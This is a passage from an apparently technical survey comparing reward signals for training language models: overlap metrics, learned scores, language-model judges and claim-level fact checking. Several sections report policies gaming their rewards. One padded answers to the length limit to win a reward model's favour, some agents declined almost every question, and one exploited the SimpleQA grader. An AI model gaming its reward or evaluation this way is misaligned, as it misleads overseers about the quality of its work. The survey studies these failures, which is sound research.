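A lower threshold produces the opposite error, missing false answers. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to match human labels on 900 answers and got values between 0.03 and 0.07, with the lowest for the model that wrote the longest answers. ROUGE-L then missed about half of the false answers and still flagged about one in eight of the true ones. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.35 to 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two people agreed with each other at 0.81. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was 0.62 to 0.78 when its prompt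 set out the factual-correctness rule. Under the faithfulness rule, which also flags true details missing from the reference, its agreement was only 0.02 to 0.31, lower than ROUGE-L's.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that the best threshold also changes from task to task. They compared several scoring methods with human labels on 450 answers and found that ROUGE-L's F1 score strongly favored short answers. This bias can distort research that uses overlap metrics to label answers. A detector that measured only answer length looked competitive when overlap metrics supplied the labels, but ranked last when a judge supplied them. The recall version of ROUGE-L agreed better with people when it required the whole reference to appear in the answer, although a list of guesses can pass that test.

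A reward needs no threshold, but in training it should give better answers higher scores. ROUGE-L looks more useful by that standard. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it scored the correct answer higher in 83% to 88% of random pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, depending on the model and taking the judge's verdicts as true. BLEU did so in 62% to 68% of pairs. But most of these pairs combined answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question.

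*CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge, shows how much averaging over many answers helps ROUGE-L. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.83 when it ranked models and 0.48 when it scored single answers. A Llama judge reached 0.95 for models and 0.79 for single answers. The ranking covered only a few models, but the pattern fits Papineni and colleagues' warning about BLEU.

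Overlap can still be informative for some kinds of long answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with reviewers' blind grades of 45 case solutions. Legal solutions use set terms, so one that covers more of the issues probably shares more words with the reference. The result may not hold even for other legal questions, since ROUGE's correlation with a language-model judge's scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.69 across three collections of model-written answers. On free-form questions about records of people's movements, *MobQA* (2025) found that ROUGE-L correlated weakly or even negatively with human judgments, while judges had correlations of 0.40 to 0.60.

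Some researchers have stopped using overlap labels. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, uses a language-model judge instead, citing the noise in ROUGE-L labels. The judge also separates false answers from refusals to answer.

### Training without a reference answer

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that exact-match rewards suit mathematics and short answers but fail on long ones, and that fixed rules are hard to write for such varied text. They didn't test this by training a policy on an overlap reward. They trained on the ELI5 questions without the human answers, so that the policy wouldn't overfit to one person's concise answer.

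For each question, RioRAG uses a language model to extract key facts from web pages and merge them into a checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, reduced if the answer exceeds a set length. For the drug trial, the checklist might contain "The trial enrolled 240 patients" and "The drug had no benefit". If the checker judges both answers correctly, the true paraphrase scores 1 and the false near-copy scores 0.5. With word overlap, a single error matters less as the answer gets longer, but a missing fact lowers the share covered by the same amount at any length.

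Wang, Ren and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO on 10,000 questions and tested it on LongFact, a benchmark of fact-seeking questions in 38 fields. Its answers covered 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 54.7% when a 32-billion-parameter model gave each answer a single overall score instead. The researchers also found that overall scores for the same answer varied from one run to the next. Replacing word overlap with a language model's overall score may therefore not be enough for long answers.

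The test favors RioRAG because, like the training reward, it measures how many facts an answer covers. A false statement lowers the reward only indirectly, by taking the place of a listed fact or making the answer too long. Nevertheless, on a second benchmark, RAGChecker, RioRAG had the lowest hallucination rate of the methods tested, at 20.9%. The best method without reinforcement learning was close behind at 22.6%.

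## When overlap rewards work, and learned similarity scores

Despite these faults, BLEU came close to a reward model in results when Chang and colleagues used it as the reward to train three chat models.

### BLEU as a predictor of votes

Before training anything, they checked whether BLEU gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and left out ties. The site stores no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as BLEU's choice.

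| Method | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper reports two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section, and the text doesn't show which is right. BLEU therefore trails that model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 900 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so even the larger gap is modest.

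Length matters as much as it did in the arithmetic above. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to grade, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 1.6 times as long. A single Claude reference gave more than 72% agreement. Across the models that wrote references, agreement fell as the difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different.

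These results are much better than ROUGE-1's on the closely matched long answers in *LFQA-E*, where it barely beat a rule based on length. The Arena pairs are probably easier, since one model may be far weaker than the other. For example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better answer shared the language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference and scored 0.18, against 0.10 for the other.

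### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset that includes reference answers. People wrote 45% of the references and language models wrote the rest. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores and ran GRPO for one pass over them, with eight answers per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. For comparison, they repeated the run using either the 8-billion-parameter reward model or random numbers as the reward. They also ran ordinary supervised training on the references.

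The scores below are averages over four benchmarks of difficult user requests, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
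| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward barely improved one model and made the other worse, so the policy must have learned something from the BLEU scores. This answers the objection that Choshen and colleagues had raised about translation, where a constant reward did as well as BLEU.

GRPO takes 1,250 steps to make one pass over the prompts, because each prompt needs eight answers. When supervised training ran for the same number of steps, about nine passes, it matched GRPO with the BLEU reward on Llama and beat it on both Qwen models. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods work too differently for an exact comparison. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having good references, which a developer can use without reinforcement learning.

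Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or tied with the reward-model-trained one's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The researchers had first removed opening words such as "Certainly!", which began 27% of the larger Qwen model's answers after BLEU training. Fewer than 1% of the references contain that word, so the model didn't learn it by matching them. GRPO probably amplified an existing habit.

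### Were the answers better supported?

The most surprising result concerns facts. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims from an answer and looks each one up with a Google search. If an answer has C claims and the search results support S of them, then

P = S/C, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

where K is the median number of claims per answer for that set of questions. P is the factual precision, and R falls below 1 if the answer makes too few supported claims. Each cell below gives the precision and then F1@K for Qwen2.5-7B.

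| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2 / 45.0 | 56.0 / 60.7 | 63.9 / 60.5 |
| LongFact | 82.6 / 81.6 | 81.6 / 87.0 | 84.9 / 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 48.4 / 51.4 | 45.0 / 50.5 | 49.4 / 54.2 |

BLEU training gave the highest precision on all three sets. It beat training with the reward model by 3 to 8 points, but on AskHistorians, which had only 100 questions, it beat supervised training by just one point. The reward model probably did worse because it grades answers without a reference, so nothing ties the policy to particular names and numbers. One wrong date hardly changes a BLEU score, but an answer that makes the same points as the reference scores far better than one that strays from them, and the points in strong references are mostly true.

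VeriScore checks the individual claims in a response, but not whether the response answers the question correctly. When asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person, the BLEU-trained model identified the person as Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date, wrongly said she was alive in October 2023, and never stated an age. VeriScore still accepted most of the 19 claims it extracted, including several about the wars she had lived through.

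### Why the writing held up

The summaries from Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model were barely readable, but Chang and colleagues had no similar problem. They attribute this to stronger starting models, good references and better training algorithms, and they tested some of these explanations.

The choice of references and prompts matters. In runs on 1,000 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, training with the dataset's own references led to an average score of 45.3, Claude's to 42.4 and Gemini's to 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy's outputs were capped at 512, so they could seldom match the references' length. The strength of the model that wrote the references seems less important, since those by the small Llama 3.1 8B led to 41.9. Prompt selection had a similarly large effect. Training on the prompts with the lowest initial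 BLEU scores led to an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest ones.

The evidence on how the starting model affects the results is incomplete. Llama 3.1 8B had probably seen few instructions before, so it first needed supervised training on all 50,000 prompts, while the Qwen models did worse with that extra step. All three models were far more capable than the networks of 2017, so these runs don't show whether training on BLEU would still ruin a weaker model's prose.

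Two other explanations are conjecture. A single pass may have been too short for the policy to find an exploit, but the researchers didn't train on BLEU for longer. BLEU's brevity penalty may also have kept answers at a sensible length. The researchers showed that BLEU needs both the penalty and the n-gram precision to predict votes well, but they never trained without the penalty. The penalty may not be essential, because training on BERTScore, which has no such penalty, worked about as well in the runs on 1,000 prompts.

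### BERTScore as a reward

BERTScore is the simplest of the learned similarity scores. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. If the reference has m words with vectors xᵢ, and the answer has n words with vectors yⱼ, then

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ), P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ), BERTScore = 2PR/(P + R)

The product xᵢ · yⱼ measures how similar two words are. Each word is paired with the most similar word in the other text, so "participants" can get credit for matching "patients". If the product were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the result would be close to token F1, except that repeated words could all match the same word in the reference.

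*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore to train summarizers with the self-critical method that Paulus and colleagues had used. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L from 29.5 to 33.9 but lowered BERTScore from 62.8 to 60.1. Training on BERTScore alone raised ROUGE-L to 31.0 and BERTScore to 66.9, and needed no supervised loss to keep the sentences readable.

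People compared summaries from the BERTScore-trained model with those from a model trained on both ROUGE-L and a supervised loss. Across 500 items, they rated the BERTScore-trained model's summary more fluent in 54% of cases and less fluent in 32%, and more relevant in 49% and less relevant in 39%. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 22% for the BERTScore-trained model and 67% for the ROUGE-trained model. Li, Lei and colleagues did not block repetition at test time, as Paulus and colleagues had, so the comparison puts the ROUGE-trained model at a disadvantage.

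Their examples also show that an error can lower the score less than correct wording does. For a headline about a Swedish referendum, the summary "eu finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro" scored 96.6. Ending it with "euro euro" lowered the score to 95.1, while ending it with "adopting euro", which is correct English and true to the article, lowered it to 90.4. The score may also miss factual errors. In the drug trial example, "found a benefit" differs from the reference by one word, and the other eight words match exactly. Their vectors may shift a little with the context, but the false answer should still score well.

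### Questions as a reward

Another approach from the same year tests whether a reader could learn the right facts from a summary. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) made questions by blanking out the names in an article, as in "___ failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix". A question-answering model then tried to fill each blank after reading only the summary. This gave two scores that don't require a reference summary: the token F1 between the model's answer and the missing name, and the probability the model gave to the correct name.

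The probability score's correlation with people's ratings was 0.33 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, which is low but higher than ROUGE-L's 0.13 and 0.18. Scialom and colleagues used a weighted sum of the two question scores and ROUGE-L as the reward, with weights fitted to human ratings. Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
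|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined reward | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Combined reward, also on the test articles | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Because the reward needs no references, the last training run could use the same articles the policy would have to summarize, and relevance rose by another 0.6 points. Setting the three weights equal, which gave ROUGE-L relatively more influence, reduced readability to 5.94.

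However, the runs also differed in how heavily they weighted supervised training. The combined-reward run weighted the reinforcement learning and supervised losses equally, whereas the ROUGE-L run appears to have followed Paulus and colleagues, who gave supervised training a weight of only 0.0016. The combined-reward run's larger supervised weight may explain part of its gain in readability. Another limitation is that the questions cover only names and similar items, so a summary that changed "no benefit" to "a benefit" would not score lower on them.

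### PrefBERT

A developer can also train a small model to predict how people would rate an answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters. PrefBERT takes the reference and the answer as input, but not the question, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It was trained to minimize squared error on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, with each rating s rescaled to (s − 1)/4.

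The researchers then used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions on 29,536 prompts, with four different rewards. GPT-4 rated all the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated the larger model's answers to 150 prompts.

| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
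| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated both models worse after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore than without that training. The ROUGE-trained 3B model repeated itself more often and gave generic answers. For instance, when asked to sort three technologies into categories, it defined them instead.

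The size of PrefBERT's lead among human raters is less clear. Its overall rating of 3.36 can't be the average of its ratings on the three datasets, which were 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. Averaging the dataset ratings gives 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the untrained model and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT comes first either way, but its lead over ROUGE-L is 0.35 points using these averages and only 0.05 using the overall ratings.

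When trained with the reward model, which does not use a reference answer, the policy learned to write until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 rated the results highly, but people did not. A more sophisticated reward can therefore be easier to exploit than ROUGE-L, whose precision term discourages padding.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yapei Chang co-wrote both papers, yet BLEU worked in one and ROUGE-L failed in the other. The choice of metric probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because BERTScore did about as well as BLEU in Chang and colleagues' runs on 1,000 prompts and about as badly as ROUGE-L in Li, Chang and colleagues' study.

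| | BLEU study | PrefBERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Not yet tuned to follow instructions, or only briefly | Already tuned to follow instructions |
| Prompts | 5,000 with low initial BLEU | 29,536 without selection by score |
| References | Human answers and newer models' answers | Reddit answers, web documents and an older model's answers |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Supervised training on the references | Improved every model in one pass | Made both models much worse |

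The best explanation, suggested by the last row, is that overlap rewards help when the references are better than what the model already writes. Supervised training makes a model imitate the references, so its effect on quality shows roughly whether they are better. In the BLEU study, the references were better. In the PrefBERT study, supervised training lowered the 3B model's GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, so the references were probably worse than the model's own answers. In both studies, overlap rewards changed quality in the same direction as supervised training did.

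PrefBERT used the same poor references and still improved the policy. It may have learned from its training on ratings to use a reference as a guide to what a good answer contains, without requiring the same wording. Alternatively, it may reward tidy formatting, since the share of answers with headings, lists and similar markup rose from 29% to 81%. Neither paper tested the other's reward on its own prompts, which would help separate these explanations. The PrefBERT study also did not separately test whether claims were true.

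### Metrics and reward models on the same tasks

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) believes that reward-model developers neglect the research tradition behind specialized scorers like these. Researchers in both fields build programs that grade text, but fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field. Gehrmann compared the two kinds of grader on two tasks.

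One task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher, using difficult pairs from a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, was more accurate than GPT-4o on translations from English, scoring 86% to 80% into Chinese and 68% to 61% into German. GPT-4o was more accurate on translations into English, scoring 71% to 59% from German and 77% to 59% from Chinese. GPT-4o also had the higher average across the four directions.

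The other task was grounding, in which the grader had to decide whether an article supports a given summary. A metric trained on human verdicts from the same collection had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts on the test examples. None of the prompted language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 0.50.

The labels are noisy, however. Two people agreed on only 73% of these verdicts, about as often as the language models agreed with people (70% to 74%). The trained metric may have partly learned the annotators' habits, and Gehrmann accepts that quirks in the annotation could have lowered the language models' results. Neither comparison involved training a policy, so neither shows which grader is harder to exploit. A dedicated metric also needs thousands of human verdicts on the specific task. When a developer has none, Gehrmann still considers a prompted language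 model useful, since it generally did better than a ready-made model for testing whether one text follows from another.

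## Language-model judges that compare an answer with a reference

If each training question has a reference answer, a prompted judge only has to check whether the policy's answer means the same thing as the reference, which is easier than checking whether the policy's answer is true.

### From verdict to reward

After the policy answers, the training program sends the judge a prompt containing the question, the reference, the answer and grading rules. The judge usually writes a short reason and then a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The program discards the reason and turns the verdict into a reward of 1 or 0, which GRPO uses in the same way as a reward from exact match.

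For the question about the first space tourist, a judge should accept "It was on April 28, 2001, aboard a Russian Soyuz" and reject "April 28, 2002". Token F1 gives the true answer 0.50 and the false one 0.67. But the judge would probably also accept the first answer with "aboard an American shuttle" in place of the Soyuz, because the reference contains only a date and Wan and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore extra text unless it contradicts the reference.

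The reward can also reflect the judge's confidence. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a judge that outputs only 0 or 1, and a "soft" reward based on the probability the judge assigned to that output. The soft reward breaks ties between answers with the same verdict, though GRPO could then magnify tiny differences in confidence.

### The SimpleQA grader

A well-known judge prompt comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe a grader with three possible verdicts. Applied to the space tourist, they work like this:

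| Verdict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and contradicts none of it | "I think it was April 28, 2001" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even if hedged | "April 28, 2001 or April 28, 2002" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know" |

The second rule removes the incentive to list several guesses, which token F1 rewards. The prompt also has rules for many minor details. If the reference is "120k", the grader should accept 115k and 124k, which round to 120k, and reject 113k. It should also accept misspelled names, and "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California".

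Partial answers are harder to classify. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the prompt counts "Malia" alone as incorrect. It counts an answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child as not attempted. Neither answer contradicts the reference. *Cortex* (2026), a project on storing information from a model's context in its weights, uses a much shorter three-way prompt that lists incomplete answers as incorrect.

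Prompts also differ in how they treat hedging. "I think it was April 28, 2001" is correct under SimpleQA's rules, but Wan and colleagues' prompt counts answers with "maybe" or "I think" as incorrect. Training with that prompt discourages a policy from hedging even when it is uncertain.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on two. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, 15 of them mistakenly. When nearly all answers are right, even rare grading errors make up a large share of the rejections, so as a policy improves, a larger share of its zero rewards will be mistaken. The researchers also estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed, for example because they were ambiguous or had more than one right answer. These checks used answers that nobody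 had optimized against the grader, and at least one policy has since learned to exploit it.

### What a policy learns from "not attempted"

In training, the third verdict needs a reward too. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns a. If the judge would accept the policy's best guess with probability p, guessing earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays when

p > (1 + a)/2

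In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried several values of *a*. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with web pages, and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the answers.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, as for a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
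| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When "I don't know" received the same reward as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped saying it. Raising its reward, a, to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by only 3.7 points. Under GRPO, the effect of this reward varies by question. With a = 0, "I don't know" gets a positive advantage when a group has more wrong answers than correct ones, because the group's average reward is then negative, and a negative advantage when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

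The result depended on the language-model judge. When the researchers replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the policy declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. This may be because the check rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference. By the formula above, that would push p below one half even for questions the policy can answer, making declining the better choice.

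A fixed reward for declining to answer can also backfire when a language model judges the answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no reward for declining, the agent answered 49.3% of test questions correctly. With a reward of just 0.05, it declined 99.9% of them and got none right, even though guessing earns a higher average reward whenever the guess has more than a 5% chance of being correct.

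GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed. In a group of 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.75, the same as a single correct answer would get in its place. Early in training, when many groups contain no correct answer, a reward of 0.05 for a refusal can therefore affect the update as strongly as a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The collapse didn't occur when the agent first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. A reward of 0.2 for declining then raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 64.9%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues did better by setting the reward for declining on each question according to how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly. They also lowered this reward when the agent declined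 too often. That agent answered 52.9% of all questions correctly, and 66.2% of those it attempted.

Giving wrong and missing answers the same reward can lead a model to stop answering rather than guess. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a search agent trained on token F1 increasingly gave no answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer fixed the problem.

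Evaluation scores create similar incentives. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues summarize SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They warn that this score always favors guessing when the guess has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Their formula implies a lower threshold of about half the current score, the same as for adding a word under token F1. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being correct. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of 9 points, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 90%.

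### Errors of token F1 on short answers

Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on 1,176 answers from search agents and collected cases where F1 was misleading.

| Reference | Answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | No |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | No |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | 1.00 | No |
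| 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | Yes |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Second | 0 | Yes |
| their nations boycotted games | Boycott | 0 | Yes |
| eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | 0 | Yes |

Better text processing would fix some of these cases. The scores for "56,000" and ℤ₂ suggest that the scorer replaced punctuation with spaces, which splits the number into "56" and "000" and breaks both mathematical expressions into the same pieces. The *SQuAD* scorer deletes punctuation instead, so it would accept "56,000" and reject ℤ₂. But no such rule can determine that a wrong day is a worse error than a missing comma, or that "Boycott" answers the question. A judge can also allow for a typing error in the reference, as in the last row.

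The list shows what kinds of errors occur, but not how often. If these errors are common, an agent can gain reward by learning to match the reference answers' formatting, such as writing numbers without commas.

### Training on a judge instead of F1

To see whether these errors matter in training, Wan and colleagues built a search agent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent could search Google and read web pages for up to ten turns. They trained one version with token F1 as the reward and another with 1-or-0 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model. Both versions used GRPO and the same training questions, and they averaged three runs of each. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the agents' answers to 1,176 test questions from ten benchmarks.

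The learning curves show the judge-trained agent doing much better, but the paper doesn't put a number on the gap. It does report that the share of correct answers rose from 61.40% for the F1-trained agent to 71.07% for the best one. That gain combines four changes:

- the judge replaced token F1
- a related algorithm, RLOO, which always learns from answers by the current policy, replaced GRPO
- the researchers added harder training questions and removed faulty or uninformative ones
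- at test time, the agent could recover from errors such as a badly formatted search request

The last change alone raised the score from 69.86% to 71.07%. The other three together account for the remaining 8.5 points or so, and it is unknown how many of those points came from the judge.

The training data was cleaned after the comparison with F1. The cleaning kept only questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as clear and as having correct and complete reference answers, which removed 62% of the original questions. The judge therefore beat F1 even on a very noisy training set. However, the judge cannot correct a wrong reference. Wei, Yang and colleagues, for example, instruct the judge in their prompt to treat the reference as always correct.

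### How far the result can be trusted

The judge that supplied the reward and the judge that graded the test are both Gemini models. If they make the same errors, an agent that learns to exploit those errors during training will also score well on the test. Wan and colleagues partly addressed this by training with GPT-5 Nano, an OpenAI model, as the reward judge, and found no clear difference in performance. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a Gemini model supplying the reward, although a Gemini model still graded the test.

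Flash-Lite and Flash gave the same verdict on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, or 97.62%. The researchers read the other 28 and found that Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 and Flash in 13. Flash-Lite was too strict in 11 of its 15 errors and too lenient in 4. Leniency is the greater danger in training, because a policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Because the researchers read only the disagreements, they couldn't find any errors that both models made.

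They also checked 100 random verdicts by hand and report "strong agreement" without a figure. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge's true error rate could still be about 3%. That would be small compared with the errors in the F1 table, so the judge was probably the better reward for these questions.

The questions all had short answers with few acceptable variants, and different judges tend to agree on such answers. *ContextBudget* (2026), a study of how search agents manage long contexts, reports a difference of less than 1% between two judges with identical prompts. On long answers, however, GPT-5 often disagreed with Fan and colleagues' annotators. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that users often ask abstract questions with many possible answers, for which rewards are much harder to assign.

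### The price of a verdict

Wan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 64 questions per training step, so the judge had up to 512 answers to grade per step, or about 164,000 over 320 steps. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 256 questions, or 4,096 answers per step, and had a second judge grade the citations.

How much overhead the judge adds depends on what the policy does before it answers. Wan and colleagues' agent already called Flash-Lite whenever it read a web page, so one more call at the end added relatively little. A policy that answers from memory may write only a few words, but the judge must still read the SimpleQA prompt, which is roughly a thousand words long, for each answer.

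Judging also adds waiting time, because the program can't compute a group's advantages until it has all of that group's verdicts. A developer can avoid queues at an outside provider by running the judge locally, but that requires hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran two copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to train a policy with 7 billion parameters.

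Another drawback is that a judge's verdicts can change, since the provider may update or withdraw its model. Wei, Yang and colleagues' comparison of three judges suggests how much this could matter. Each judge graded the same methods on CRAG, and the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
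| Untrained model | 5.3 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Supervised training | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| GRPO, 0 for "I don't know" | 37.2 | 35.6 | 39.7 |

GRPO's advantage is large enough to hold under any judge, but the order of the other two methods reverses when Gemma is the judge. The judges compared here are different models, so an ordinary update to one model might change the results less. A developer who uses an open-weight judge can keep the same version indefinitely.

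### What search agents use in 2026

Wan and colleagues list seven earlier projects that trained search agents on token F1, including DeepResearcher, R1-Searcher, StepSearch and Tool-Star. Three papers from 2026 also train on F1. *SIGHT* adds a small bonus for searching, and *SAAS* uses F1 because it gives a smoother signal than a right-or-wrong score. *SearchGym* switches to a judge to evaluate the finished agent, on the grounds that meaning matters more than matching strings.

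Partial credit can make a training run look more successful than it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formatted answer. In one set of runs, the agent trained on F1 with the minimum reached the highest reward during training, 0.358, compared with 0.216 for the agent trained on exact match. But 20.5% of its answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 21.6% for the exact-match agent.

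Other developers combine rules with a judge. *SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, first applies checks such as exact match and numerical equality, and calls a judge only when they are inconclusive. Its developers value the judge for recognizing paraphrases and translations but consider its rewards less stable than rule-based ones. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), an agent that works with images as well as text, also tries exact match first. Its judge then looks for the correct answer anywhere in a report, so a report that mentions several candidates might pass even though the SimpleQA grader would reject it.

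*Argus* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge for its training reward and follows each benchmark's judging procedure for evaluation. This separation makes it less likely that an agent scores well only because it learned to produce answers that the training judge favors.

*T-Search* (2026) trains an agent that only retrieves documents, and rewards it for how much of the required evidence it finds rather than grading answers. *T-Search* also tested precision and F1 over the retrieved passages as rewards, but early in training these led the agent to search less and stop with incomplete evidence.

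## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A judge that compares an answer with a short reference can miss errors in the rest of the answer, such as the American shuttle in the answer about the first space tourist. To catch these errors, a program can split the answer into claims, or short statements that a judge can check one at a time, and look for evidence on each. The judge then passes the claim about the date and fails the one about the shuttle. The program combines these pass or fail labels into one number, and the formula it uses has a large effect on what the policy learns.

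### Splitting, searching and labeling

Researchers first built such programs to evaluate models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people and broke each biography into "atomic facts", each conveying one piece of information. They used facts instead of sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Freelancers then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A model's score is the average share of supported facts in its answers, or factual precision. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that estimated the score with an error of less than 2%.

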